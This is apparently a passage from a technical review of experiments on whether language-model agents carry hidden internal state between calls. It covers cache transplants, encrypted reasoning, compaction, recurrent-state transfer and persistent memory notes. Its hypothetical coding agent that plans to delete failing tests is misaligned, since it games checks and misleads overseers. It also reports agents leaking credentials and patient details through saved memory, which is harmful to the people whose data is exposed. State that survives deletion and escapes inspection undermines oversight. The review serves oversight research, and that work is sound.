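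Training may also explain part of the gap. The model was trained to continue from summary entries computed with the block in view, never from rebuilt ones. Some of its errors could come from this unfamiliar state rather than from losing particular facts about the problem. Training a second model on rebuilt entries would show how much of the gap remains.

Even the original entries do not fully replace the deleted text. On the 2026 competition, the model that kept them scored 57.3%, while a version trained on the same solutions without summaries or deletions scored 64.7%.

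### A passcode from a deleted block

To find out what the cache entries retain, the researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of existing solutions. The summaries' wording stayed the same and was unrelated to the passcode. The researchers then trained a probe to read the digits from the cache entries of different summaries and tested it on passcodes that were not in its training data. Random guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

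| Entries the probe read | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the block containing the passcode | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Next summary, written after that block's removal | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| Summary written before the passcode appeared | 10.8% | 10.7% |

The middle row is the most surprising, because the model computed those entries when it could no longer attend to the block with the passcode. The digits could reach the third summary only through the second summary's entries. *MEMENTO* includes the last row as a control, since a model cannot store a passcode it has not yet read.

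The signal was almost absent in the model's early layers. For the third summary, the probe's accuracy was 10.8% in Qwen3-8B's fourth layer and 26.5% in its last. A token's keys and values in the first layer depend only on the token itself, so information from other tokens has to enter through attention and build up over the layers.

The researchers repeated the test in a transformer with four layers and 810,000 parameters. In its last layer, the probe's accuracy was 26.2% one block after the target and 21.4% two blocks after. Seven blocks after the target, accuracy was still about 1.3 times chance. The amount of leaked information hardly changed during training, while the model's accuracy on its task rose from 77% to 95%. The leak therefore seems to come from how attention works rather than from learning.

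The passcode was useless for solving the problems, so the probe shows only that a deleted block can leave readable traces. The accuracy comparison shows that the state of the entries affects the model's accuracy, but not which traces the model uses. Together, these results make it plausible that an agent carries state forward after its harness deletes its reasoning. They don't show that reasoning about, say, five failed tests would leave a trace strong enough to make the agent delete the tests.

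### Why this is not yet persistence between calls

The recomputed condition resembles what a server usually does after a harness compacts an agent's history. The next request contains a summary in place of the old messages, so the server has to compute new cache entries from the summary onward. *MEMENTO* calls conventional compaction a "restart-style handoff" for this reason.

The resemblance ends when the harness sends the complete record, because rebuilding the cache then loses nothing except possibly some numerical precision.

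In the condition with kept entries, the model writes its blocks and summaries in a single call, so the server never has to match a new request to an old cache. This system is unusual because it removes some cache entries during a generation, when normally they are all kept.

To keep the entries for another call, the server would have to save them when the request ended and attach them to the next one. Ordinary prefix caching looks up entries by the tokens that produced them, but here some of those tokens are gone. The system turns prefix caching off while it removes blocks, and it cannot yet reliably reuse the altered cache in a later turn. The researchers have not tested the system on dialogues or long agent runs.

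If a server saved and reused such entries, they would meet the definition of carried state, because replacing one cache with the other would change the model's performance.

### Where a model thinks its answer came from

Afendulev and colleagues found a more specific effect in the experiment described earlier. They copied the cache entries for a question and its answer from one run into another. The model's report of whether the answer came from the document or its own knowledge then matched the run the entries were copied from.

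The experiments used four models from the OLMo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The transplant worked in both directions in every eligible case. A case was eligible only if the unedited model gave the expected answer and named the expected source. Between 92% and 100% of runs met this condition, except in the smallest OLMo model with an irrelevant document, where 81–82% did. With longer paragraphs from Wikipedia, 97.2–100% of reports followed the donor.

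The model must have used something that its earlier processing left in the cache entries for the question and answer. Editing the document's entries after the answer had no effect on the model's report, so the model was not simply rereading the document. Comparing the answer with facts learned in training would not explain the result either, because an answer such as "Paris" fits those facts equally well in both runs.

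Where this information was stored varied between models. In the two smaller models, copying the question's entries alone changed 87–100% of reports. In the two larger models, this worked in only one direction. For example, it made Qwen3-32B name the document in every case, but made it name its own knowledge in only 14.2% of cases.

Afendulev and colleagues then isolated the part of the cache responsible in the two smaller models. They subtracted the average values in runs with an irrelevant document from those in runs with a supporting one, which gave a direction, u, for each layer. After copying the donor's values, they restored only the recipient's component along this direction:

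v = v_D − ⟨v_D, u⟩u + ⟨v_R, u⟩u

Here v_D and v_R are the donor's and recipient's value vectors, and ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far a vector v extends along u. If this value is 3 in the donor and 1 in the recipient, the formula changes the donor's value to 1 and leaves the rest of its vector unchanged. They made a similar correction to the keys.

| Edit to the question and answer entries | OLMo-3-7B: reports changed | Qwen3-8B: reports changed |
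|---|---|---|
| Copy the donor's full entries | 100% | 100% |
| Copy them, but restore the recipient's component along u | 1.1% | 0% |
| Copy them, but restore a different part of similar size | 100% | 94.7% |
| Copy only the donor's component along u | 97.9% | 100% |

A small part of the cache therefore carries nearly the whole effect. Pushing the values along the same direction while the model was answering could also change the answer. For example, a document might give the capital of France as Tokyo, which conflicts with the model's memory. When the instructions favoured the document, a push towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's to the remembered answer. When the instructions favoured memory, a push towards the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's to the document's answer.

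These pushes were twice the size of the average natural difference, so they show that such a state can switch answers, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Random pushes of the same size switched at most 4.1% of answers, except in OLMo, where they switched 24% when the aim was to move the model towards the document. The experiments don't show whether the direction records that a relevant document was present or that the model used it.

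In an ordinary conversation, the document stays in the history and a new call can compute the same trace again, so the trace would add something only if the document disappeared. Afendulev and colleagues removed the document's entries but kept the later ones. After a real deletion, an ordinary server would recompute the question and answer without the document on the next call. The experiment did not include that condition, so we cannot tell from it how much the report would change.

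### Calculations carried by dots

A model can also store the results of a calculation while processing meaningless text. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put strings of dots, numbers or letters between a question and the place where the model had to answer. They either told the model not to reason in words or gave it no opportunity to.

Some of the questions were small systems of equations. For example, if x = 51 and y = 2x − 21, then y is 81, and 3y − 79 is 164. With this kind of filler, the models used the extra positions to compute, which raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such problems from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%.

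To test whether the answer depended on what those positions held, Brauer and colleagues matched 409 pairs of problems with the same final arithmetic but different values of y. In each pair, they copied the cache entries for 100 dots from the first problem into the second. The dots were the same in both problems, and the second problem's question stayed in place.

The transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases (95% interval 30.3–39.4%), but the new answer matched the donor's in only 6.4% (4.2–8.8%). Most changes produced a number that was neither the original answer nor the donor's. A transplant could also do that by disrupting the calculation, so the 34.7% is weak evidence that it transferred the donor's value of y.

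The model's ranking of possible answers provides better evidence. The donor's answer typically rose from 236th to 15th place, which random disruption would be unlikely to cause. On simpler questions, such as adding 93 to Mozart's age at death, the transplant made the model give the donor's answer in 13% of 500 pairs.

In another experiment, the model had to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and the paired questions differed in only one of them. Copying the entries for all the dots moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Copying only the entries at the 12 positions where the researchers could most often read the changed number moved it up 65 places. Copying those at the other 41 positions moved it up 12 places and never produced a full swap. This difference makes general disruption an even less likely explanation.

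The question contains information about y, but the dots after it do not. If a harness resends both, the next call can repeat the calculation. If it resends only the dots, the model cannot recover y from a rebuilt cache, though the original cache might still contain it. Brauer and colleagues did not test this case, and their transplants took place within a single input.

### Reasoning steps without words

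Some experimental models replace written reasoning with a few internal steps. At each step, the model feeds a vector of numbers back into itself instead of choosing a word. These steps leave no trace in the usual text record, so it matters more which part of the model carries their results.

Ding and colleagues tested this with SCIT, the transplant protocol described earlier, using problems like the one about Alice's balls. They counted a transplant as successful if the predicted new answer became the most likely of a small set of answers, usually four.

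At each step, the model has a hidden state (the vector it will feed into the next step) and a cache of keys and values from earlier positions. Ding and colleagues tested these parts separately. Copying only the keys changes which earlier positions the model attends to, while copying only the values changes what it retrieves from them.

In two small models based on GPT-2, most of the effect came from the values. Copying them from all layers, or from the last third of the layers, made the predicted answer win in at least 99.6% of cases. Copying only the keys or only the hidden state worked much less well. In the main model, copying values from the ninth and tenth of its 12 layers was enough in 87.5–90.8% of cases, but copying them from the last two layers was enough in no more than 2.9%.

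The result was also spread over several reasoning steps. Copying only the latest position's values worked in 20.3% of cases in the main model, while copying the last three or more worked in at least 98.4%. When Ding and colleagues replaced the values in the last third of the layers with ones from an unrelated problem, the original answer remained the top answer in only 21.1% of cases. In the other GPT-2 model it did so in 60.6%, too often to meet their standard for showing that those values were necessary.

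The pattern mostly did not recur in other models. Ding and colleagues trained three new versions with the same general method, and values from the same two layers worked in only 4.9–13.8% of cases. In a model with 8 billion parameters, copying the cache entries of the internal steps never changed the answer in the main arithmetic test. Copying the entries for the written question always did, even before the model had taken any internal steps. The entries that determined the answer were therefore ones that a new call could recompute from the question.

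In one small trial, 48 pairs of problems could use different numbers of internal steps. The table shows how often each transplant succeeded:

| State copied from the donor | Successful transplants |
|---|---|
| Cache entries of the internal steps and hidden state | 47 of 48 |
| Cache entries of the internal steps alone | 27 of 48 |
| Hidden state alone | 14 of 48 |
| Cache entries of the written question | 0 of 48 |

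In a model like this one, a server that saved only the keys and values would omit the vector needed for the next step, so restoring the cache alone might restore only part of the reasoning. However, if the calculation involves no random choices, a fresh call could repeat all the internal steps from the original question, so their absence from the text does not by itself make them carried state.

### A history that can correct the state

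In an object-tracking experiment, Dai and Fan gave a model a transplanted state that conflicted with a complete written history. They gave the model four objects and a series of swaps, then asked where an object was.

For example, suppose a key starts in box 1, a coin in box 2, a ring in box 3 and a pen in box 4. The recipient's history swaps the contents of boxes 1 and 2, then of boxes 2 and 4, so the key ends up in box 4. The donor's history swaps the contents of boxes 1 and 3, then of boxes 2 and 4, so the key ends up in box 3. The last swap has the same wording in both histories, but the objects are in different places when the model reads it.

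Dai and Fan replaced the recipient's internal states for the last swap with the donor's and left all the recipient's text unchanged. If they had also replaced the earlier swap's words, a new answer could have come from the changed text.

After the transplant, Gemma 4 26B gave the location from the donor's history in 28–59% of questions, depending on the condition. After a sham version of the edit, it did so in 13–39%. The ranges overlap, and the effect was much weaker than in the source-report experiment. The model also sometimes gave the donor's location for reasons unrelated to the transplant.

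The model still correctly reported the swap that differed between the two histories in all 48 cases in every condition. It kept an object that neither history moved in its original place in at least 45 of 48 cases. The edit changed where the model placed some objects without making it misread the swaps.

Written reasoning undid the transplant's effect in 38 of 39 cases, because the text contained everything needed to work out the locations. In this experiment, a state left over from earlier processing could make an immediate answer wrong, but it rarely did so when the model first reasoned through the text in writing.

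Reasoning corrects some kinds of state better than others. Dai and Fan also measured the longest task that models could handle with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved object tracking in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6, but improved counting of identical items by a factor of only 1.07. A model tracking swaps can refer back to named boxes, but in a row of identical items, a note such as "20 so far" does not show which item was the twentieth.

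So the same leftover state could influence an agent more on some tasks than on others. The agent might drop an outdated belief about a file lock when it rereads its log, but keep a wrong running total even with the complete text still in context, because the total is hard to check.

### How the experiments compare

The effects in this table are not on a common scale, since the studies measured different things.

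| Experiment | Held fixed | Moved or rebuilt | Effect | Main controls | Real call boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MEMENTO* | The problem and each existing summary's wording | Summary entries recomputed without the deleted blocks | Accuracy fell from 66.1% to 50.8% | For the passcode probe, a summary written before the passcode | No, one continuous generation |
| Source reports, Afendulev and colleagues | Question, answer and recipient's document | Entries for the question and answer | 100% of eligible reports followed the donor | The run's own entries; a donor from the same condition | No, edited between an answer and the next question |
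| Filler, Brauer and colleagues | The question and the dots | Entries for the dots | 34.7% of answers changed; 6.4% became the donor's | Positions with little readable information, in a related task | No, one input |
| SCIT, Ding and colleagues | The recipient's written problem | Hidden state, keys, values or whole cache segments | Late values carried the result in the main small model; question entries did in the larger one | Matching answers from different calculations; unrelated problems | No, edited during internal reasoning |
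| Object tracking, Dai and Fan | The recipient's full history | Internal states for the last swap | Donor's location in 28–59% of questions, against 13–39% with a sham edit | Sham edits; questions about the swaps themselves | No, one input |

All five experiments kept or inserted internal state directly, whereas a normal new call would have to load that state from a saved cache or compute it again. *MEMENTO* is the closest to practical use because its server, in normal operation, deletes text but keeps the cache entries that the text influenced.

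Splitting the task into two requests would test persistence more directly. The server could end the first request after a summary, then start the second from either the saved cache entries or entries rebuilt from the remaining text. If the saved entries still gave better results than the rebuilt ones, the system would have carried state from one call to the next. An agent on an ordinary server might not do the same, because the server might never keep entries from text the harness had deleted.

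## What else do deployed agents carry between calls?

Providers usually keep a saved cache for minutes or hours, but an agent can resume a task after a week. State that lasts that long must be stored elsewhere, such as in encrypted data, a provider's database or a file. These places differ in who can read them and whether they are part of the model.

### Reasoning the developer cannot read

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) gives an example in which a developer asks the model o4-mini for a joke. The model generates 148 tokens, 128 of which are reasoning tokens. The developer receives the joke and an identifier for the reasoning, but not the reasoning itself.

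If OpenAI stores this reasoning, the developer can give it back to the model by referring to its identifier. If the developer doesn't allow OpenAI to retain data, the server sends an encrypted copy, which the developer returns with the next request. The server decrypts the copy in memory, uses it to generate the next response and then discards it. Anthropic's thinking blocks work similarly, with a signature that lets the server check that nobody has altered them.

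OpenAI describes the encrypted copy as an encrypted version of the reasoning tokens, so the model gets back text, although the company's term "reasoning state" might suggest a snapshot of activations. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models write their reasoning as readable messages in the "analysis" channel.

OpenAI's stored conversations, which let the developer send only the new message, are in a database outside the model.

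Hidden text can easily be mistaken for carried state. Suppose a developer sees identical commands and test results in two runs of the coding agent. In one run, the hidden reasoning ends with a plan to delete the tests if they fail again, and in the other it ends with a plan to ask the user. The runs may well diverge at the next call because the model receives different hidden reasoning in its input.

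For this reason, the history H in the definition of carried state includes encrypted reasoning, and a replay must include it too. A developer can estimate the effect of this reasoning without reading it, by running the same visible history with and without it. OpenAI made such a comparison on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software tasks, and found that including the reasoning improved results by about 3%.

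Some servers drop reasoning from earlier turns even if the developer sends it back, so an experimenter needs to know the server's rules as well as the contents of the request.

### What a compacted history contains

Compaction is harder to classify. In OpenAI's automatic version, the developer sets a threshold (200,000 tokens in the company's example). When the context passes it, the server creates an encrypted compaction item, drops older context and continues generating. This can happen mid-response, so a model can lose part of its history within a single call.

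According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, one encrypted item replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and encrypted reasoning, while the user's messages stay word for word. In a sample response from OpenAI, a user's request for a web page about a dog-petting café is still readable next to an encrypted string.

Several details in OpenAI's guide suggest that this item is at least partly text, though Bolin's description of it as preserving the model's "latent understanding" could mean that it contains vectors from inside the model. The guide calls the item a summary that the model produces, and the developer's setting for how much the model reasons applies while it writes that summary. Automatic compaction also saves the definitions of any tools the developer added during the conversation.

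The item is also unlikely to contain a complete KV cache. The models in *LatentPort*, which have 4 and 9 billion parameters, need 32,768 bytes of KV cache per token. A 200,000-token context would therefore need about 6.6 gigabytes, far too much to send back and forth with every request. The item also cannot just point to a cache that OpenAI has kept, because compaction works even for customers who forbid retention. It could still contain a small set of vectors alongside the text.

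If the item is only text, the model rebuilds its internal state from that text on the next call. If the item also contains vectors computed from the deleted messages, and these affect the model's behaviour in ways the remaining text does not determine, the system has carried state between calls, even though the developer's computer stores it. Replaying the item in a fresh process cannot distinguish the two cases, because it would restore the item's contents either way.

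The contents of the compaction item also depend on how compaction starts. If a developer adds a tool called `lookup_ticket` and the server later compacts automatically, the model can still call the tool. If the developer triggers compaction by hand within a request, the item omits the tool's definition and the developer has to supply it again. An agent may therefore stop using a tool after compaction because it no longer has the definition.

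OpenAI does not specify whether the server recomputes the cache for the remaining text after compacting in the middle of a response. This could matter, since recomputing the summaries' cache entries made the model in *MEMENTO* less accurate.

### Saving and moving recurrent state

Recurrent state is internal to the model, and a server can save it. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, the two models in *LatentPort*, are hybrids with 32 layers each. Eight layers use ordinary attention and keep keys and values for every token. The other 24 use a design called Gated DeltaNet, in which each layer keeps a set of fixed-size matrices. Each matrix S changes with every token:

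S̄_t = α_t · S_{t−1}

S_t = S̄_t + β_t (v_t − S̄_t k_t) k_tᵀ

The first step weakens the old contents by a factor α. The second step takes S̄_t k_t, the value the memory currently returns for the key k_t, and moves it part of the way towards the new value v_t. If the memory were a single number, 10, with α = 0.9, β = 0.5, a key of 1 and a new value of 5, it would first fall to 9 and then move to 9 + 0.5 × (5 − 9) = 7. Other starting numbers and inputs could also lead to 7, so the state does not record exactly how it arose.

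The recurrent layers also keep a short record of their most recent inputs, called the convolution history. After 4,096 tokens, the attention cache takes up about 134 megabytes and the recurrent layers' state takes up about 52 megabytes. Only the attention cache grows as the text gets longer.

Saving this state and restoring it in the same model reproduced the original outputs exactly in all 16 tests per model, at lengths from 256 to 2,048 tokens.

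The main experiment moved the state to a different model. The 4B model read the first 4,096 tokens of a book, and its state went to the 9B model, which had not read any of them. Linear formulas, fitted on other documents, translated the attention cache into the 9B model's format. The recurrent state could either go through a similar translation or be copied unchanged, since its dimensions are the same in both models. The 9B model then received the actual text one token at a time and predicted each next token. The table shows the average prediction error over 64 tokens from each of 64 books, in nats per token:

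| State available to the model | Error |
|---|---|
| 9B model that read the text itself | 2.161 |
| 9B model with translated attention cache and copied recurrent state | 2.291 |
| 4B model that read the text itself | 2.307 |
| 9B model with everything translated | 2.368 |
| 9B model with translated attention cache only | 3.115 |
| 9B model with no earlier state | 3.246 |
| 9B model with everything translated, from the wrong book | 3.316 |

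The 0.948-nat gap between the right and wrong books, mentioned earlier, comes from swapping the whole state, including the attention cache, so it does not show which part carries the content. Adding the recurrent layers' state to the attention cache reduced the error by 0.747 nats, making the correct next token about 2.1 times as probable on average. The error fell for all 64 books.

In this transfer, the attention cache alone was little better than no state. The evidence comes from one pair of closely related models and short stretches of prediction. The 9B model also received the correct text after each prediction, so its errors could not build up as they might when an agent continues from its own output.

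A fresh call by the same model can rebuild the recurrent state from the complete text, so the result does not mean that hybrid agents have any carried state in ordinary use. But some systems restore the state only approximately.

*LatentPort* cites two methods that do this. Tail-Replay reconstructs the recurrent state from only the most recent part of the text. DASC compresses the saved state, then fills the gaps with zeros or recomputes a limited part. With these methods, two calls with the same complete text could have different internal states, depending on what the server did earlier. The likely effect is a loss of information. If the coding agent's five failed tests were far back in the text, the recurrent layers might retain less information about them under Tail-Replay, though the attention layers could still access the test reports.

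### Do the weights change during use?

The Gated DeltaNet update is also a small learning step. If the layer's error on the latest token is

½‖v_t − S̄_t k_t‖²

then moving S̄_t against the gradient of this error, with step size β_t, gives exactly the second equation above. A hybrid model therefore trains a small memory as it reads. Since Qwen3.5 is publicly available, learning during use already exists in this narrow sense. But the memory starts afresh with each new text unless the server restores a saved copy, and the model's ordinary weights stay the same.

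S0 tuning, another method that *LatentPort* cites, learns starting values for these matrices before the model processes a prompt. The learned values can change the model's behavior in every run, but they contain no information about what happened in any particular run.

Codex, Claude Code, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw do not update the model's ordinary weights between calls. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which are personal agents, as self-improving. Both improve by writing user profiles, notes and reusable instructions called skills. Both can run on closed models such as GPT-5.5, whose weights they cannot change.

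### Notes that outlast a conversation

Most of what agents keep for later is ordinary text, stored outside the model in files a person can usually open. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists memory, skills, tools, work passed to other agents, session summaries and shared files among the carriers of state in current harnesses.

Mao and colleagues tested whether such notes can spread a user's mistaken claim from one conversation to another. In one case, a user insists that throwing things away is never the right way to tidy a room, and recommends cataloguing and storing everything instead. The agent records this preference in the user's profile. In a new conversation, the user asks for a guide for clients with cluttered rooms, without mentioning the method. The agent's guide still tells clients to catalogue every item.

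Mao and colleagues ran the benchmark's 1,600 tasks with 16 models in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. After a five-turn conversation, they deleted the history, the temporary tool outputs and the runtime cache, then asked three questions in a new conversation in the same workspace. The claim could reach the new conversation only through notes that the agent had chosen to write.

The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of runs in which it had not. Nothing from the first conversation reached the second group, so the questions and the model's own tendencies must have caused those failures. The comparison is therefore necessary to estimate how much the saved claim contributed.

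The gap of 32.5 points may overstate the effect of the notes, because the agents chose what to save and may have saved claims they were already more likely to agree with. Comparing runs of the same task reduced the gap to 28.4 points, but this does not account for every difference between the runs.

Changing the notes provides stronger evidence. With the model MiniMax-M3, Mao and colleagues tried three kinds of correction before the second conversation. The table shows how often later answers on the same topic still relied on the claim:

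| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent is told to treat all notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Correcting the note worked better than retracting the claim in conversation, as expected if the note carries the claim between calls. About three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two rounds of editing, so the agents may often have added a correction without removing the claim.

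In another test, a strong instruction not to save the claim reduced the share of Hermes-Agent runs that saved it from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3%. If the instruction worked only by preventing notes, each prevented note would have to lower that run's chance of failure by about 70 percentage points (6.0/8.6). That is more than twice the observed gap, so the instruction probably helped in other ways too. For example, the notes that were still saved less often presented the claim with more authority than the user had given it.

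Newer models failed less often. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But the four newest models still failed 2.4 times as often when the agent had saved the claim (40.8%) as when it had not (16.8%).

### The same questions with more memory

If agents keep saving notes, they could become riskier over weeks even if the model itself doesn't change. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied this with office assistants in *Remembering More, Risking More*. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might store details of one diabetic patient's treatment and later include them in a reply to another.

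In the first experiment, an email agent processed 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an American energy company, from before its collapse. Total violations rose both with and without memory. The emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive, so the rise did not show that memory was responsible.

To hold the requests fixed, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions. They gave each copy the same 40 requests, and nothing from these tests went back into memory. They also ran each request without any memory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the response with memory was unsafe, the response without it was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to the memory. The rate for a memory system a after ℓ interactions is

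q_a(ℓ) = (number of requests with a memory-induced violation) / (number of requests)

This rate generally rose as memory grew. On the two artificial datasets, it reached about 30–50% for systems that searched widely through old records, but often stayed at 10–20% for one that favoured recent messages. Shuffling the earlier interactions did not remove the rise, so the amount of stored content mattered more than its order. However, one system that organises its memory as a tree had a much lower rate after a full shuffle.

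These figures do not show how common the problem is in everyday use, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues deliberately included requests that had caused violations in a pilot test. Randomly chosen requests gave lower violation rates, but with the same upward trend.

The measure can also count some differences that are due to chance. Suppose memory had no effect and every response independently had a 10% chance of being unsafe. Only the response with memory would be unsafe in 9% of cases (0.1 × 0.9). Checking that the content came from memory excludes some of these cases, and chance alone would not explain why the rate rises as memory grows.

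A second experiment tested OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw, on 20 programming tasks. Each agent had a note from its own earlier work, and following the note could expose a password or other credential. Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept the note fixed and added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated records to the agent's memory. Violations became more common in all seven combinations of model and agent. With GPT-5.4, for instance, they rose to two of the 20 tasks in OpenClaw and six in SecLaw.

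Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that extra text draws attention away from safety instructions, and that routine records about software settings make access to credentials seem normal. The experiment does not separate these explanations, because the added text made the input longer and was also about similar work. Adding the same amount of text about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help distinguish them. In either case, the agents read the extra material as text, so the rise does not require internal state carried between calls.

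### Claims of hidden state without memory

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, argues that agents can have implicit state that lasts across sessions and spreads to other agents. According to the paper's lay summary, this happens "even when no memory is explicitly stored". Wang places the persistence in the software around the model and calls the model itself "stateless", so this is not evidence that the model carries state internally.

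Agents also carry state in the tool registry, a list in the harness that links each tool's name to the program that runs when the model calls it. For example, one agent might register a tool called `normalize_data` that writes dates as 2026-12-05. If a second agent calls the tool expecting 12/05/2026, it gets 2026-12-05 instead. The first agent's choice of format persists through the registry, even though the second agent's conversation doesn't mention it.

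Wang's experiments used several channels:

| Experiment | Main result | How information reached the later step |
|---|---|---|
| Injected facts, preferences and instructions in 20 models | Models adopted the injected content in 20–100% of runs | Text in the prompt, or tools and response rules in the harness |
| Tool tasks with a fresh or persistent registry | Task success was 74.7% with a fresh registry and 74.4–74.6% with a persistent one | Tool registry and automatic triggers in the harness |
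| Each mechanism switched on or off | No effect without links between names and programs; 95% and 45% in two models with those links alone | Names and the programs or rules linked to them |
| Ten further turns with Llama 3.1 8B | Injected preferences and instructions still affected all ten runs | The continuing conversation |
| Four agents working in sequence | Affected outputs rose from 40% at the first agent to 75% at the last | Messages, tool results or the shared registry |

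The ten-turn experiment comes closest to testing whether a model stays in a certain state, but the injected text remained in the conversation, so each call could read it again. The results also varied with the type of content. An instruction to end replies in a certain style affected nine of ten runs at first but only one after ten turns. Llama rejected a false claim throughout, while two Qwen models eventually adopted injected facts in a separate 20-turn test.

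The on/off experiment does not isolate a cause inside the model either. Without the links between names and programs, the injected content could not reach the model, so the 0% result follows partly from the design, as Wang acknowledges. Wang also withdrew several statistical tests from earlier versions because the data needed to reproduce them were missing.

Wang also describes a case in which a plugin for AutoGPT, an early agent program, survives a restart because the program saves its state to disk. Wang put this scenario together from documented features and did not run it. Even if it works as described, a saved program carries the state between calls, and a developer could inspect that program.

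Wang's experiments show that deleting a conversation may not fully reset an agent, and that the reason can be missing from ordinary logs. To support the stronger claim in the lay summary, an experimenter would have to clear the conversation, registry, files and saved plugins, then show that the effect remains, which Wang's experiments do not do.

Text can also carry information without a dedicated memory feature. In *Position*, Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) found that people can induce models to store information in outputs that the models later reread, but did not claim that today's models do this unprompted.
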